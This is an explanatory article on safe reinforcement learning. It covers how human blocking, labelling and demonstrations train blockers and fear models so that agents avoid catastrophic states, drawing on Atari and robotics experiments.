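# Learning which states are catastrophic from human interventions and labels

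## Why ask people which states are catastrophic?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trying things and observing how well they turn out. The program learns that a mistake is bad by making it, which is a problem when some mistakes are unacceptable. Several methods therefore rely on a person, the overseer, to judge what is bad. The overseer stops the program before a bad action, marks bad outcomes afterwards, or shows how to do the task safely, and a model learns to generalise from what the overseer did.

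### Reinforcement learning in brief

The learning program is the agent, and whatever it acts on is its environment. At each time step, the agent observes a state (for a robot, its position and sensor readings) and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, with transition probabilities the agent usually does not know, and the agent receives a reward, a number that scores the step. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. If the next state depends only on the current state and action, this setup is a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning.

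The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return. The return from time t is the sum of the rewards from then on, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G(t) = r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), the discount factor γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. This gives the agent a mild incentive to hurry. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

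A delivery robot can carry parcels across a building by three routes. Route A runs along the edge of a stairwell and earns a total reward of -2. Route B goes down a corridor and earns -3. Route C passes through a laboratory that no one enters and earns -5. The trips are short enough to ignore discounting. The rewards account for time and battery charge but not for falling down the stairs, so an agent that maximises total reward takes route A.

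### What trial and error costs

Suppose one trip in a thousand along route A ends at the bottom of the stairwell, and the designer adds a penalty F for the fall. The average reward of route A is then -2 - F/1000, so F has to exceed 1,000 before the corridor becomes the better choice. The designer can easily set such a penalty, but the robot learns of it only by falling. After a thousand trips along route A, there is still a 37% chance that the robot has never fallen, and in that case all its data favour route A.

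Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) state in *Trial without Error* that, without prior knowledge, a model-free agent will not avoid a catastrophic action until it has tried that action or a similar one. Such an agent learns how good actions are without learning to predict their consequences. A model-based agent does learn to predict them, so it could explore safe regions, build a good model of the world and foresee the danger, much as chemists know to avoid certain substances that no human has ever encountered. But even a robot that can foresee the fall still has to learn, from the reward or from a person, that the fall is unacceptable and a scratched bumper is not.

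Better algorithms would still face this difficulty. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) describe a "Heaven or Hell" problem with two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent has no information about which is which, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result. Most learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that no mistake is final, either because the agent is reset after each attempt or because every state can be reached from every other.

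Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) dropped that assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They considered agents that are guaranteed to eventually behave optimally in any computable environment. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, and they proved that with probability 1 it ends up destroyed or incapacitated (meaning, roughly, that none of its own actions could destroy it any more). The proof assumes that the environment doesn't offer near-maximal reward forever. The result concerns idealised agents, so it doesn't predict what will happen to a particular robot, but it gives a reason to doubt that the problem will disappear as learners improve.

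A single exploratory step can be catastrophic. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that chooses on each round between abstaining, for a reward of 0, and acting, for a reward of at most 1 with no lower limit. Its regret is the gap between its total reward and that of the best choices. If the situations it meets can be unfamiliar enough (formally, if their average distance from familiar ground is infinite), then for some reward functions an agent that always acts on the first round has infinite expected regret. Their remedy requires no human help. The agent acts only where the situation is fairly familiar and the evidence so far does not already establish that acting is harmful. This works if enough situations are familiar. Liaw and Plaut show that if all of them are remote, there is no safe way to explore, and no algorithm can guarantee that average regret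 shrinks to zero.

Under certain conditions, an agent can avoid catastrophe more reliably if it can ask a person for help. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) model an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. The payoff of each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe on that step, and the agent tries to maximise the product of the payoffs. A 99.9% chance of safety per step gives only a 37% chance of safety over a thousand steps. Plaut, Zhu and Russell first prove that, in general, an algorithm either asks constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. They then prove that if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn in the ordinary, catastrophe-free setting, both the rate of asking and the shortfall against the mentor can fall to zero. The proof relies on what they call local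 generalization, meaning that an action the mentor took in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. That is plausible for two stretches of the same corridor, but it helps little in the laboratory, which resembles nothing the mentor has dealt with.

An agent that learns about catastrophes only from experience may also forget what it learned. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) found that a deep Q-network, a standard deep learning agent, keeps returning to catastrophic states as long as it is learning. Once its policy avoids those states, they nearly disappear from its training data, and the network loses what it had learned about them. Lipton and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imagined self-driving car that has to hit a few pedestrians periodically to remember that this is undesirable.

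### Why rules, simulators and copying do not suffice

Instead of asking people, designers can hard-code rules against catastrophic states. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, think this works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance, as with a robot helicopter programmed to gain altitude whenever the ground is too close. For an agent that runs a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation, there are too many possible failures to anticipate. Some constraints are also hard to write down even when everyone knows them. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the safe gap between cars merging on a highway, which depends on speed, traffic and weather. For the delivery robot, "keep one metre from the stairwell" is an easy rule to write,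 but nobody can write the corresponding rule for the laboratory without knowing what is in there.

Researchers routinely train agents in simulation, where mistakes do no harm, but the results are only as good as the simulator. In *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap*, a 2026 benchmark study of reinforcement learning on physical devices, an agent trained in simulation scored below 0.03 on the real systems, a near-complete failure. That result concerns performance rather than catastrophes, but a robot that misjudges real friction could also misjudge the edge of a stairwell. People are even harder to simulate, and Saunders and colleagues point out that safety matters most in tasks involving people. *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (2026) also describes an "objective gap", where the simulator counts a failure as a success, such as a part pushed to the right depth that would not hold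 in a real fixture. A simulator can misclassify catastrophes in the same way, because the designer still has to list which outcomes count as catastrophic.

The third alternative is imitation, which means recording a person who does the task well and training a policy to copy the recorded actions. The copy starts out much safer than a random policy, but small errors carry it into states the person never visited, where it has no actions to copy and makes more errors. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) calls this compounding errors. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs cases with continuous actions, such as steering angles, in which the error of a smooth, deterministic copy grows exponentially with the length of the task, even though the system itself damps out disturbances. If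 the system can be unstable, no method that learns from recorded demonstrations alone avoids this in the worst case. The paper also shows that sufficiently varied demonstrations limit the errors, and earlier results for discrete actions show less severe compounding. Imitation is therefore a reasonable way to begin. Saunders and colleagues recommend it for this, but warn that any later trial-and-error training can bring catastrophic behaviour back.

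### Two definitions of catastrophe

Saunders and colleagues do not formally define catastrophic actions, but leave the judgment to a human overseer. A catastrophic action is one that the overseer "deems unacceptable under any circumstances", including at the very start of training. For example, the overseer would let a car perform badly by driving slowly while it learns, but would intervene if it were about to hit a pedestrian.

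Lipton and colleagues define catastrophes as states that, according to prior knowledge, an optimal policy would rarely or never visit. They also define danger states, from which a catastrophe is only a few steps away, and assume that an optimal policy rarely visits those either.

The two definitions usually cover the same things, but not always. In one test, Saunders and colleagues declared it catastrophic for the paddle in the video game Pong to go near the bottom of the screen. That is harmless in the ordinary game, and a perfect player would have no reason to avoid it. Only the first definition covers this case, because it is catastrophic only in that the overseer says so.

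In the robot example, the edge of the stairwell is clearly a danger state, yet the policy that is optimal for the stated rewards runs along it on every trip, so Lipton and colleagues' assumption fails. We can repair the assumption by saying that the truly optimal policy accounts for the harm of a fall. But then the "prior knowledge" in the definition is a person's view of how bad a fall is, which is close to what Saunders and colleagues asked for. Lipton and colleagues describe a realistic case where high reward lies close to danger: a robot barber whose reward keeps increasing as the shave gets closer, until the razor cuts the customer.

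Defining catastrophic states in terms of the optimal policy makes it possible to prove that the agent loses little reward by avoiding them. There is no such proof when a human overseer defines them, but the overseer's definition applies to harms that nobody has managed to express as a reward.

### Three ways to ask, and what they demand

In *blocking*, the overseer checks each action the agent proposes before the agent takes it, and replaces catastrophic actions with safe ones. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a grid of squares in which reaching the goal is worth +1 and entering a lava pit is worth -200. When the agent tries to step into the lava, the overseer blocks the action, leaves the agent on its square and gives it a reward of -200 or worse, so the agent learns to avoid the lava without entering it.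 The overseer doesn't need to list the forbidden actions in advance and can judge situations as they come up.

But blocking requires constant attention and quick recognition. In the Pong test of Saunders and colleagues, the overseer needed 0.8 seconds per observation on average, with the game slowed down, and many real tasks can't be slowed down. The overseer must also foresee the catastrophe in time to avert it. This takes no expertise at the stairwell, but when the decisive error comes hundreds of steps before the harm, the overseer would have to understand the task very well. Because nobody can watch forever, the usual plan is to train a blocker, a classifier that learns from the overseer's decisions and then intercepts actions in the overseer's place.

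In *labelling*, the overseer looks at a state after the outcome and says whether it was a catastrophe. This requires the least of the person. Lipton and colleagues assume only that the overseer can recognise catastrophes after the fact, so they don't need speed, foresight or skill at the task. The labels can train a fear model, which predicts the probability of catastrophe within a set number of steps and lowers the agent's reward accordingly. The drawback is that some catastrophes have to happen before they can be labelled, which is acceptable when a robot falls down a simulated stairwell but not when the barber's customers are harmed.

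*Demonstrating* requires neither watching the system nor letting accidents happen. The person does the task safely, and a method called constraint inference works out from the recordings which states or actions the person was avoiding. But the person must be able to operate the system, and Liu and colleagues note that this limits where the approach applies. Someone who can't fly a helicopter might still be able to shout "stop" at the right moment. A demonstration is also the least direct of these signals, because it records what the person did but not why.

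### How a learned judgment can be wrong

Each method replaces the person with a model at some point, and the model can make two kinds of error. A false negative is a catastrophic state or action that the model treats as safe, and a false positive is a safe one that it treats as catastrophic. A blocker typically outputs a score, and designers can lower the threshold for blocking to reduce false negatives. This also produces more false positives, possibly so many that the agent cannot learn its task. Since a single false negative may be the accident that the method is meant to prevent, Saunders and colleagues set the threshold to favour false positives.

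Error rates from testing hold only for states like those in the test. Distribution shift is a difference between the states a model was trained on and the states it is used on. Amodei and colleagues mention speech recognisers that were trained on clean recordings, do badly on noisy ones and still give wrong answers with high confidence. A safety check built on a learned model can fail in the same way, with no sign that it is wrong. A blocker almost always faces distribution shift, because the agent it guards is still learning and keeps moving to new parts of the environment. The extreme case is an unseen state, which is unlike any that the overseer watched, labelled or demonstrated.

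The robot's laboratory is such a state, and ordinary errors can lead the robot there. With route A correctly blocked, the robot prefers the corridor at -3 to the laboratory at -5, so the gap in everyone's knowledge does no harm. If the blocker then develops a false positive and blocks the corridor too, the best remaining route is C, through the laboratory.

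## How can a person's blocking decisions train an automatic blocker?

Saunders and colleagues trained blockers to take over from a human overseer in three Atari video games. They call their scheme Human Intervention Reinforcement Learning.

### From overseer to blocker

Training starts with a fresh agent and a slowed-down game. When the overseer blocks an action, the game receives a safe action instead, and the agent receives a penalty rather than that action's reward.

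The scheme needs both the substitution and the penalty. With substitution alone, the agent would receive the safe action's reward each time it proposed the dangerous one, so it would have no incentive to stop proposing it.

Each decision adds one example to a training set: a state, a proposed action, and a label for whether the overseer blocked it. Saunders and colleagues had two of their own researchers act as overseers for about 4.5 hours, then paused the game and trained the blocker on these examples. The blocker is a convolutional network, a type of neural network suited to images. It takes a colour picture of the screen (sharper than the one the agent receives) and the proposed action, and outputs a score between 0 and 1. Training pushes the score towards 1 for blocked actions and towards 0 for the rest. The Pong network had only two convolutional layers of four filters each. For the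 other two games, the researchers used a larger network and corrected labelling mistakes by hand.

The researchers started with a very low threshold for blocking and raised it until the agent could learn the game. This doesn't guarantee zero false negatives, because they could check the threshold only against catastrophes they had already labelled.

Ideally, the blocker would also learn from the overseer which safe action to substitute, but Saunders and colleagues used simpler rules. In Pong, the substitute was always "up". In Space Invaders, it was the agent's own move without the shot. In Road Runner, the agent had to choose again until the blocker accepted its choice. The blocker let through whichever action had the lowest score so that the agent always had a move. In a state where every action is catastrophic, this rule permits a catastrophe.

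The game then ran at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours, with the blocker checking every action. The agent kept learning during this time, but the blocker was no longer being trained.

In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders argues that it is often easier to check whether an action is safe than to specify the best one. For example, he suggests that a reviewer could block a chatbot's offensive replies before users see them, without having to write better ones.

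### Results in three games

Losing an Atari game does no real harm, so the researchers had to choose what to count as a catastrophe. In Pong, it was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, where the player shoots at descending aliens from behind barriers, it was shooting one of those barriers. In Road Runner, where a bird flees from a coyote, it was losing a life on the first level.

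The agent can avoid all of these at the last moment, by moving the paddle up, holding fire or running away. Saunders and colleagues chose them for that reason, so the overseer didn't need to be good at the game. Losing a point in Pong would have been much harder to block, because the ball may already be out of reach by the time the loss is obvious. The delivery robot can avoid its fall at the last moment only if it can stop at the edge. If it carries a heavy load and needs three metres to brake, the overseer has to block it much earlier, and the blocker has to learn a subtler pattern.

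Without oversight, agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With the human overseer and then the blocker, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell 50-fold, from one death in 200 frames to one in 10,000, but at the lower rate ten million frames of training still contain about a thousand deaths. An earlier Road Runner blocker had done much worse because the agent found a way of dying that the blocker did not detect. Deaths in Road Runner are more varied than the catastrophes in the other two games, and the few hours of labels did not cover them all.

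Even in Space Invaders, part of the game nearly went unlabelled. The agent starts each episode on the left of the screen. When the overseer blocked it from shooting the left barrier, it learned to stay to the left of that barrier, where it received no penalties. For many episodes it never went under the other two barriers, so the overseer had nothing to label there. Saunders and colleagues estimate that collecting enough examples would have taken 70 hours. Instead, they started some episodes with the agent in the centre or on the right. This worked because they noticed the gap and could place the agent anywhere, which is harder to do with a robot in a building.

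The researchers also tested whether a blocker trained on one agent would work on others. They applied the Pong blocker to agents with different network designs and settings, to one that used a different learning algorithm, and to one that had learned to seek the catastrophe because they had rewarded it for entering the forbidden zone. The blocker stopped every attempt to enter the zone and did not prevent any agent from mastering the game. A few hours of a person's work can therefore serve for many experiments. Pong is a favourable case, though, because whether the paddle is about to enter the zone depends on little more than its position and the proposed move, whichever agent is playing.

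### Why the blocker has to stay

To find out whether the penalty would be enough without the blocking, Saunders and colleagues trained a second group of agents. An overseer blocked their catastrophic actions at first, as before. After that, the agents still received the penalty for a catastrophic action, but nothing stopped them from taking it. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the highest total reward an agent could earn in an episode, so a catastrophe could never pay. (In Space Invaders, the learning algorithm cut every reward to +1 or -1, which ruled out such a large penalty.)

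These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents with no oversight, but in all three games the catastrophe rate did not seem to be falling toward zero. The agents under the blocker also improved faster and scored much better, even though blocking changes what an agent's actions do and so could have made the games harder to learn.

The catastrophes may continue because of the forgetting that Lipton and colleagues described, or because of chance. The Pong agent assigns a probability to each action and picks one at random according to those probabilities, so it occasionally takes even a very improbable action.

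Saunders and colleagues separated the two explanations by counting how often a Pong agent under the blocker tried to enter the forbidden zone. They ran the agent with learning on and with learning off, and in each case had it either draw its actions at random or always take the most probable one. The table gives the attempted catastrophes per episode.

| | Draws actions at random | Always takes the most probable action |
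|---|---|---|
| Learning on | 0.012 | 0.079 |
| Learning off | 0.003 | 0 |

Removing the randomness while the agent kept learning increased the attempts more than sixfold, which suggests that chance was not their main cause. Turning learning off but keeping the randomness cut them by three quarters, and they stopped completely only when the agent neither learned nor chose at random. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3. This may explain why the learning agent did worse without randomness, since it then chose the catastrophic action whenever learning had made that action the most probable.

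Saunders and colleagues explain in a short 2018 version of the work that the blocker avoids this problem because it is fixed. It doesn't keep training on data that no longer contains catastrophes. Because the agent does, the blocker must stay in place at least as long as the agent keeps learning.

It is less clear whether a finished agent still needs a blocker. In the 2020 interview, Saunders says the agent should eventually stop proposing blocked actions and then be safe to deploy. The zero in the table supports this for an agent that has stopped learning and no longer acts at random. But that result comes from one game, in which the agent kept meeting the kinds of situation it had trained on.

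### How much human time it takes

The overseer has to keep labelling until the training set contains enough catastrophes. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time with a simple formula:

human time = time per label × observations per catastrophe × labelled catastrophes

In Pong, the overseer took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, and the blocker needed 120 labelled catastrophes. The overseer therefore had to spend about 0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 seconds, or 4.4 hours.

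Catastrophes were this common only because the agent had just started learning. After about 200,000 frames it had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, and the number of observations per catastrophe rose to around 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent this careful, labelling would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, or more than 330 eight-hour working days.

The better an agent avoids catastrophes, the longer it takes to train its blocker. For the same reason, an agent that learns quickly can require more human work. The blocker would still be worth having, because an agent that avoids catastrophes may stop doing so in a new environment or forget what it learned.

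Catastrophes can also be rare because they are hard to reach. In another Atari game, Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a large set of rooms and can die by walking off a ledge. Saunders and colleagues estimate that agents of the time might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges, and that a person would need at least a year to oversee them. At 0.8 seconds per frame, it would take two and a half years of continuous work. Their three test games avoided this problem because every catastrophe they defined could happen near the start. If the overseer of Road Runner had had to wait for the second level, the work would have grown by orders of magnitude.

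People can't do much about the first factor in the formula. Saunders and colleagues put the minimum time per label at 0.1 seconds, which would reduce the 110 days to about two weeks. A blocker that learns from fewer examples would reduce the third factor. To reduce the second, Saunders and colleagues suggest using agents that explore aggressively and attempt many catastrophes early on, perhaps after training in a simulation to seek them out. The overseer would block these attempts, and the blocker would get more examples to learn from than a careful agent would provide.

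When the scheme works, it saves a lot of human time. For Space Invaders, Saunders and colleagues report that labelling about 40,000 frames took four hours, while the agent needed 5 million frames to reach its final performance. At the same rate, a person would need 500 hours to watch all of the training. The paper gives 125 hours, which would be right if the person had to check only every fourth frame, because the agent chose a new action once every four frames.

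### Fewer labels with a model-based agent

In *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019) tried to reduce human labelling by changing the agent that the person oversees. Their agent is model-based at first. It chooses each action by generating random action sequences, predicting their outcomes and taking the first action of the best sequence. A person blocks unsafe actions for the first 1,000 steps, and then a blocker trained on those decisions takes over. After 200 episodes, the successful ones become starting examples for a model-free agent, which trains for another 1,000 episodes under the same blocker.

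Prakash and colleagues tested this hybrid in two small worlds. One is a 4×4 grid with squares on fire. The other, Island Navigation, shows the agent a 32×32-pixel image of an island surrounded by water that the agent must not enter. In Island Navigation, a blocker trained on 1,000 steps of the model-based agent matched the human decision in 89% of test cases, compared with 78% for one trained on 1,000 steps of a model-free agent. With 2,000 steps, the figures were 100% and 86%. They think the model-based agent produced a better spread of examples.

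A blocker can catch nearly all unsafe actions and still be of little use because it also blocks many safe ones. In their results, with 500 steps from the model-free agent, the blocker caught 98% of unsafe actions, but 47% of the actions it blocked were safe.

For the main comparison, the researchers counted how often each agent entered a catastrophic state during training. They used the 1,000-step blockers because perfect ones would have hidden the differences between the agents.

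| | 4×4 grid | Island Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free agent | 162 | 188 |
| Model-free agent with blocker | 54 | 157 |
| Hybrid agent | 49 | 100 |
| Hybrid agent with blocker | 7 | 22 |

In Island Navigation, the blocker alone prevented 31 catastrophes, while changing the agent alone prevented 88. Much of the improvement therefore came from using an agent that made fewer mistakes.

The hybrid agent's blocker had missed no unsafe action in its test set, but the agent still ended up in the water 22 times. Distribution shift is a plausible cause, because the blocker learned from the first 1,000 steps and then oversaw more than a thousand episodes while the agent kept changing.

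### What interventions mean on a robot

Many later robotics projects have no separate blocker and use the person's interventions to train the robot's policy directly. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues, 2018) taught a simulated drone to land on a small platform. A person first demonstrated the landing, then watched the trained policy fly and took over with a joystick when it went wrong. Each correction was added to the training data. For the same amount of human interaction, combining demonstrations with corrections worked better than demonstrations alone, and it needed 32% less data on average.

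In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) trained a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot without any reward. When the person takes over, their method assigns a value of +1 to the person's action and -1 to the action the robot had proposed. A standard reinforcement learning update then spreads these values to earlier steps, so the robot also learns to avoid what led up to the intervention. Within 15 minutes of training, the robots could follow a person or move forward without collisions.

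This takes far less time than training a blocker and then an agent. But the person's judgment exists only in the robot's policy, and nothing checks the robot's actions after the person leaves. The forgetting test in Pong is a reason to want such a check if the robot keeps learning.

People who supervise robots also step in for reasons that have little to do with catastrophe. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot while it learned three manipulation tasks. They tended to intervene when the robot had stopped making progress, and their corrections were better than the robot's own action in only 51.8% to 69.9% of cases, according to a reference estimate of how good each action was. A classifier trained on these interventions would learn to recognise a robot that is stuck rather than one that is about to do harm. In the Atari experiments, by contrast, the researchers were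 the overseers and blocked only what they had agreed to call catastrophic.

Some methods try to interpret interventions before learning from them. *MILE* (2025) models the decision to intervene, assuming that people step in when they expect the robot to fail, and uses this model to train the policy. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) also learns when an expert would intervene, but uses the result to decide when to call the expert. *BEE* (2026) predicts how a person would correct a proposed movement and how consistent the corrections would be along each dimension. The policy has to stay close to the human correction along dimensions where people are consistent, but can look for something better along the others. BEE's average success rate was 91.2%, against 57.5% and 42.1% for two competing methods.

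### Robots that intervene in their own training

In 2026, several groups automated the intervention itself. The system closest to the original blocker is *Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026), built to prevent failures that a person would have to fix, such as a broken object or a ball that rolls out of reach. A learned model predicts where the robot's next few actions would lead and how likely they are to end in failure. If the risk is too high, a separate recovery policy chooses the action. Unlike a fear model, which lowers the reward, this system replaces the action. As in the Atari scheme, the safety components stay fixed while the robot learns.

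Li and colleagues also addressed the shortage of catastrophes. Before training, a person deliberately steers the robot into various failures and records them, which makes the number of observations per catastrophe in the labour formula very small. The person also records how to do the task and how to recover from near-failures. The three sets of recordings take 30 to 60 minutes per task in total. The approach only works for failures that someone can stage without doing too much damage. In one test, the robot had to keep an object from hitting a wall, and the researchers assumed that the object was fragile.

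On three tasks with a real robot arm, the system reduced failures during training by 73.1% compared with the same learning method without the safety components. It also improved task performance by 11.3% on average. In simulation, it reduced failures by 43.6% on average, but on the hardest of four tasks the robot still had about 3,400 failed episodes in a million training steps. Reductions of this size would prevent many objects from being broken, but the number of failures is still far from the standard of zero that Saunders and colleagues set.

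Other systems mainly address wasted time. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, argue that the largest cost of supervising a learning robot is slow, unproductive exploration rather than catastrophic failure. Their system estimates the robot's progress V on a scale from 0 to 1 and computes a risk score from the last eight steps:

R(t) = (1 - V(t)) × Σ 0.9^i × (0.005 - ΔV(t-i)), for i = 0 to 7

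Here ΔV is the progress made in one step, and 0.005 is the expected progress per step. The score rises when the robot keeps falling short of that rate, and the first factor shrinks the score as the task nears completion. When a network trained to predict this score predicts trouble, the system looks up a similar situation in its memory, finds a state from which that attempt went well, and steers the robot towards a state like it. The training labels for the trigger come from plateaus and drops in estimated progress, so they contain no human judgment about which states are dangerous.

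Deng and colleagues added this system to HIL-SERL, an established method in which a human operator corrects the robot throughout training. Across five tasks, the share of steps under human control fell from 34.3% to 14.6%, and the average success rate rose from 81% to 88%.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the operator with geometric rules rather than a learned model. Their system, AutoSERL, records one demonstration of the task. If the robot strays more than two centimetres from the relevant part of the demonstrated path, AutoSERL generally moves it back. If the robot gets stuck near the object, AutoSERL returns it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. In the basic tests, the rules switched off permanently once the robot completed an episode with fewer than ten interventions.

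On six tasks, such as plugging in a USB stick and hanging up a spoon, robots trained this way succeeded in all 50 trials. On five of the six, training took no longer than with a human operator, and for the spoon it took 35 minutes instead of 70. The demonstrated path kept a safe distance from obstacles, so staying near it also prevented collisions. This is a simple way to keep a robot safe when one path is enough, but the rules contain no information about states away from that path.

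*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches on five tasks and added a new approach, in which a scheduler learns alongside the robot. The scheduler repeatedly chooses whether to let the robot follow its own policy, correct it towards a demonstrated path, or run a scripted program for the task. It incurs a small penalty for using either form of help. It must also leave the robot without help at regular intervals to measure how much the policy has improved.

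| System | What decides when to intervene | Average success | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | A human operator | 83.67% | 54.03% |
| AutoSERL | Fixed rules from one demonstration | 73.67% | 14.29% |
| UniIntervene | A model trained beforehand | 83.67% | 18.84% |
| UniIntervene++ | A scheduler that learns during training | 89.67% | 0.77% |

AutoSERL did much worse here than in its developers' tests. In one case, the robot closed its gripper without catching the ring it was supposed to move. The rules returned the robot to the demonstrated path but did not reopen the gripper, so it went to the target without the ring.

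The 0.77% for UniIntervene++ measures only human work. Some form of help, nearly all of it automatic, controlled the robot for 56.04% of the training steps. The robot became more independent over time. On the ring-moving task, its own policy was in control 35.78% of the time at first and 90.51% by the end, while its success rate without help rose from zero to 88.33%. But when Lin and colleagues removed the scripted program, success fell to zero on both tasks they checked.

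In both UniIntervene systems, a person still judges what is dangerous. Deng and colleagues write that human supervision remains important for rare and unsafe failures, and Lin and colleagues keep human takeover as a safety override that the scheduler does not control. In their experiments, the few remaining takeovers came mostly early in training, when the policy could still move the robot into unsafe states.

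## How does a fear model learn from labelled catastrophes?

Lipton and colleagues' intrinsic fear algorithm trains a fear model on catastrophes that someone labels after they happen, unlike a blocker that learns from judgments made in advance.

### From one label to a penalty

The agent is a deep Q-network. For each action in a state, it estimates a Q-value, the total reward it expects from taking that action and then acting as well as it can. It stores its experiences in a replay buffer and trains on random batches of them. Each update moves a Q-value towards a target, which is the reward the agent received plus the highest Q-value in the next state.

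The fear model is a second neural network that takes a state and outputs a number between 0 and 1. It has its own danger buffer and safe buffer. After a catastrophe, the algorithm puts the states from the last few steps before it into the danger buffer and the episode's earlier states into the safe buffer. The number of steps is fixed and is called the fear radius. If the delivery robot falls down the stairwell on its 40th step and the fear radius is 5, the person only has to report the fall, and the algorithm counts the last five states before it as dangerous and the first 35 as safe.

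After every step, the fear model trains on a batch that is half danger states, with the label 1, and half safe states, with the label 0. Its output then enters the target of the Q-network (leaving out discounting):

target = reward + highest Q(next state) - λ × fear(next state)

The fear factor λ sets the size of the penalty. If a catastrophe ends the episode, there is no next state to evaluate, and the target is the reward minus the full λ. Lipton and colleagues raised λ gradually from zero because this made training more stable.

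The half-and-half sampling can push the fear model's output far above the real probability of a catastrophe. Suppose route A takes 100 steps, 20 of them along the edge of the stairwell, and the robot has fallen once in a thousand trips. Edge states make up the whole danger buffer but only a fifth of the safe buffer. A well-trained fear model will therefore output about 1 / (1 + 0.2) = 0.83 at the edge, although the real chance of falling within five steps is below one in a thousand. The output is better read as a warning score than as a probability.

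With λ = 0.5, the penalty for 20 steps along the edge is 0.5 × 0.83 × 20 = 8.3. The total for route A drops from -2 to about -10, so the robot switches to the corridor, whose total is -3. To get the same result with an ordinary penalty for the fall itself, the designer had to set that penalty above 1,000.

### Why the danger buffer prevents forgetting

An ordinary Q-network can forget catastrophes even when they carry a large negative reward, because the replay buffer eventually discards those experiences. Keeping every experience helps only a little. Ten falls with a fear radius of 5 produce 50 danger states, and if the buffer also holds a million other experiences, only about one in 625 random batches of 32 will include a danger state. Catastrophes are rare enough that the fear model can keep all of its danger states, and it trains on 16 of them in every batch of 32, however long ago the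 falls happened.

The fear model's output at the edge would rise towards 1 after the robot changes its route, because the safe buffer would fill with corridor states and edge states would become a smaller share of it.

Replaying catastrophes more often is not enough by itself. Lipton and colleagues tried this with an ordinary Q-network, saw no improvement, and concluded that the agent needs the wider danger zone. *Of Mice and Machines* (2025), which compares simulated agents with real mice avoiding a predator, reports a partly similar result. A standard method for replaying important experiences more often made the agents learn faster but barely changed how they behaved. Greatly increasing the share of threatening experiences led the agents to take more varied paths and keep closer to the walls, as the mice did.

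### What the theorem guarantees

The penalty changes what the agent maximises, so it could make the agent worse at its task. Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on this loss when all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an optimal policy is in danger states with probability at most ε. The policy that is best under the penalty then earns at most λ × ε less average reward than the optimal policy.

The proof starts with the optimal policy, which incurs at most λ × ε in average penalties and so still earns at least its usual reward minus λ × ε. The policy that is best under the penalty must do at least as well with penalties included. Its true reward is at least as high, because penalties never add reward.

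For ε = 0.01, a fear factor of 0.5 lowers average reward by at most 0.005, which is negligible. A fear factor of 40 could lower it by up to 0.4, or 40% of the reward range. Lipton and colleagues used both values in their experiments.

The theorem limits how much reward the agent loses, but not how many catastrophes it causes. With λ = 0, the agent loses no reward, which is the best possible guarantee, but it also has no protection against catastrophes.

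The guarantee also depends on ε, which the algorithm does not measure, so the designer has to judge beforehand which states good behaviour will visit. On route A, a fifth of the steps are at the edge, so ε is 0.2. Even if we rescale the rewards to between 0 and 1, a fear factor of 40 gives a bound of 8, which is larger than any possible loss and so is uninformative.

A second theorem shows that the reward lost to errors in the fear model shrinks as the number of training examples grows, but increases with a larger fear factor. The constants in the proof are too large for practical use. Even for a fairly simple class of models, with a VC dimension (a standard measure of complexity) of 100, the bound on the error rate is above 100% until there are about 330,000 examples. An appendix adds an error term for changes in the states the agent visits.

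### Results in five games

Lipton and colleagues designed the first game, Adventure Seeker, to expose forgetting. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1, and each turn moves left or right by 0.01, plus random noise. The reward equals the position, so the player does best near the right end, but going past either end is a catastrophe. The player can solve the game by moving right below a certain point and left above it. The ordinary Q-network found a good policy at first, but with more training it ended up always moving right. With a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 40, every agent stopped falling off the hill within 14 runs.

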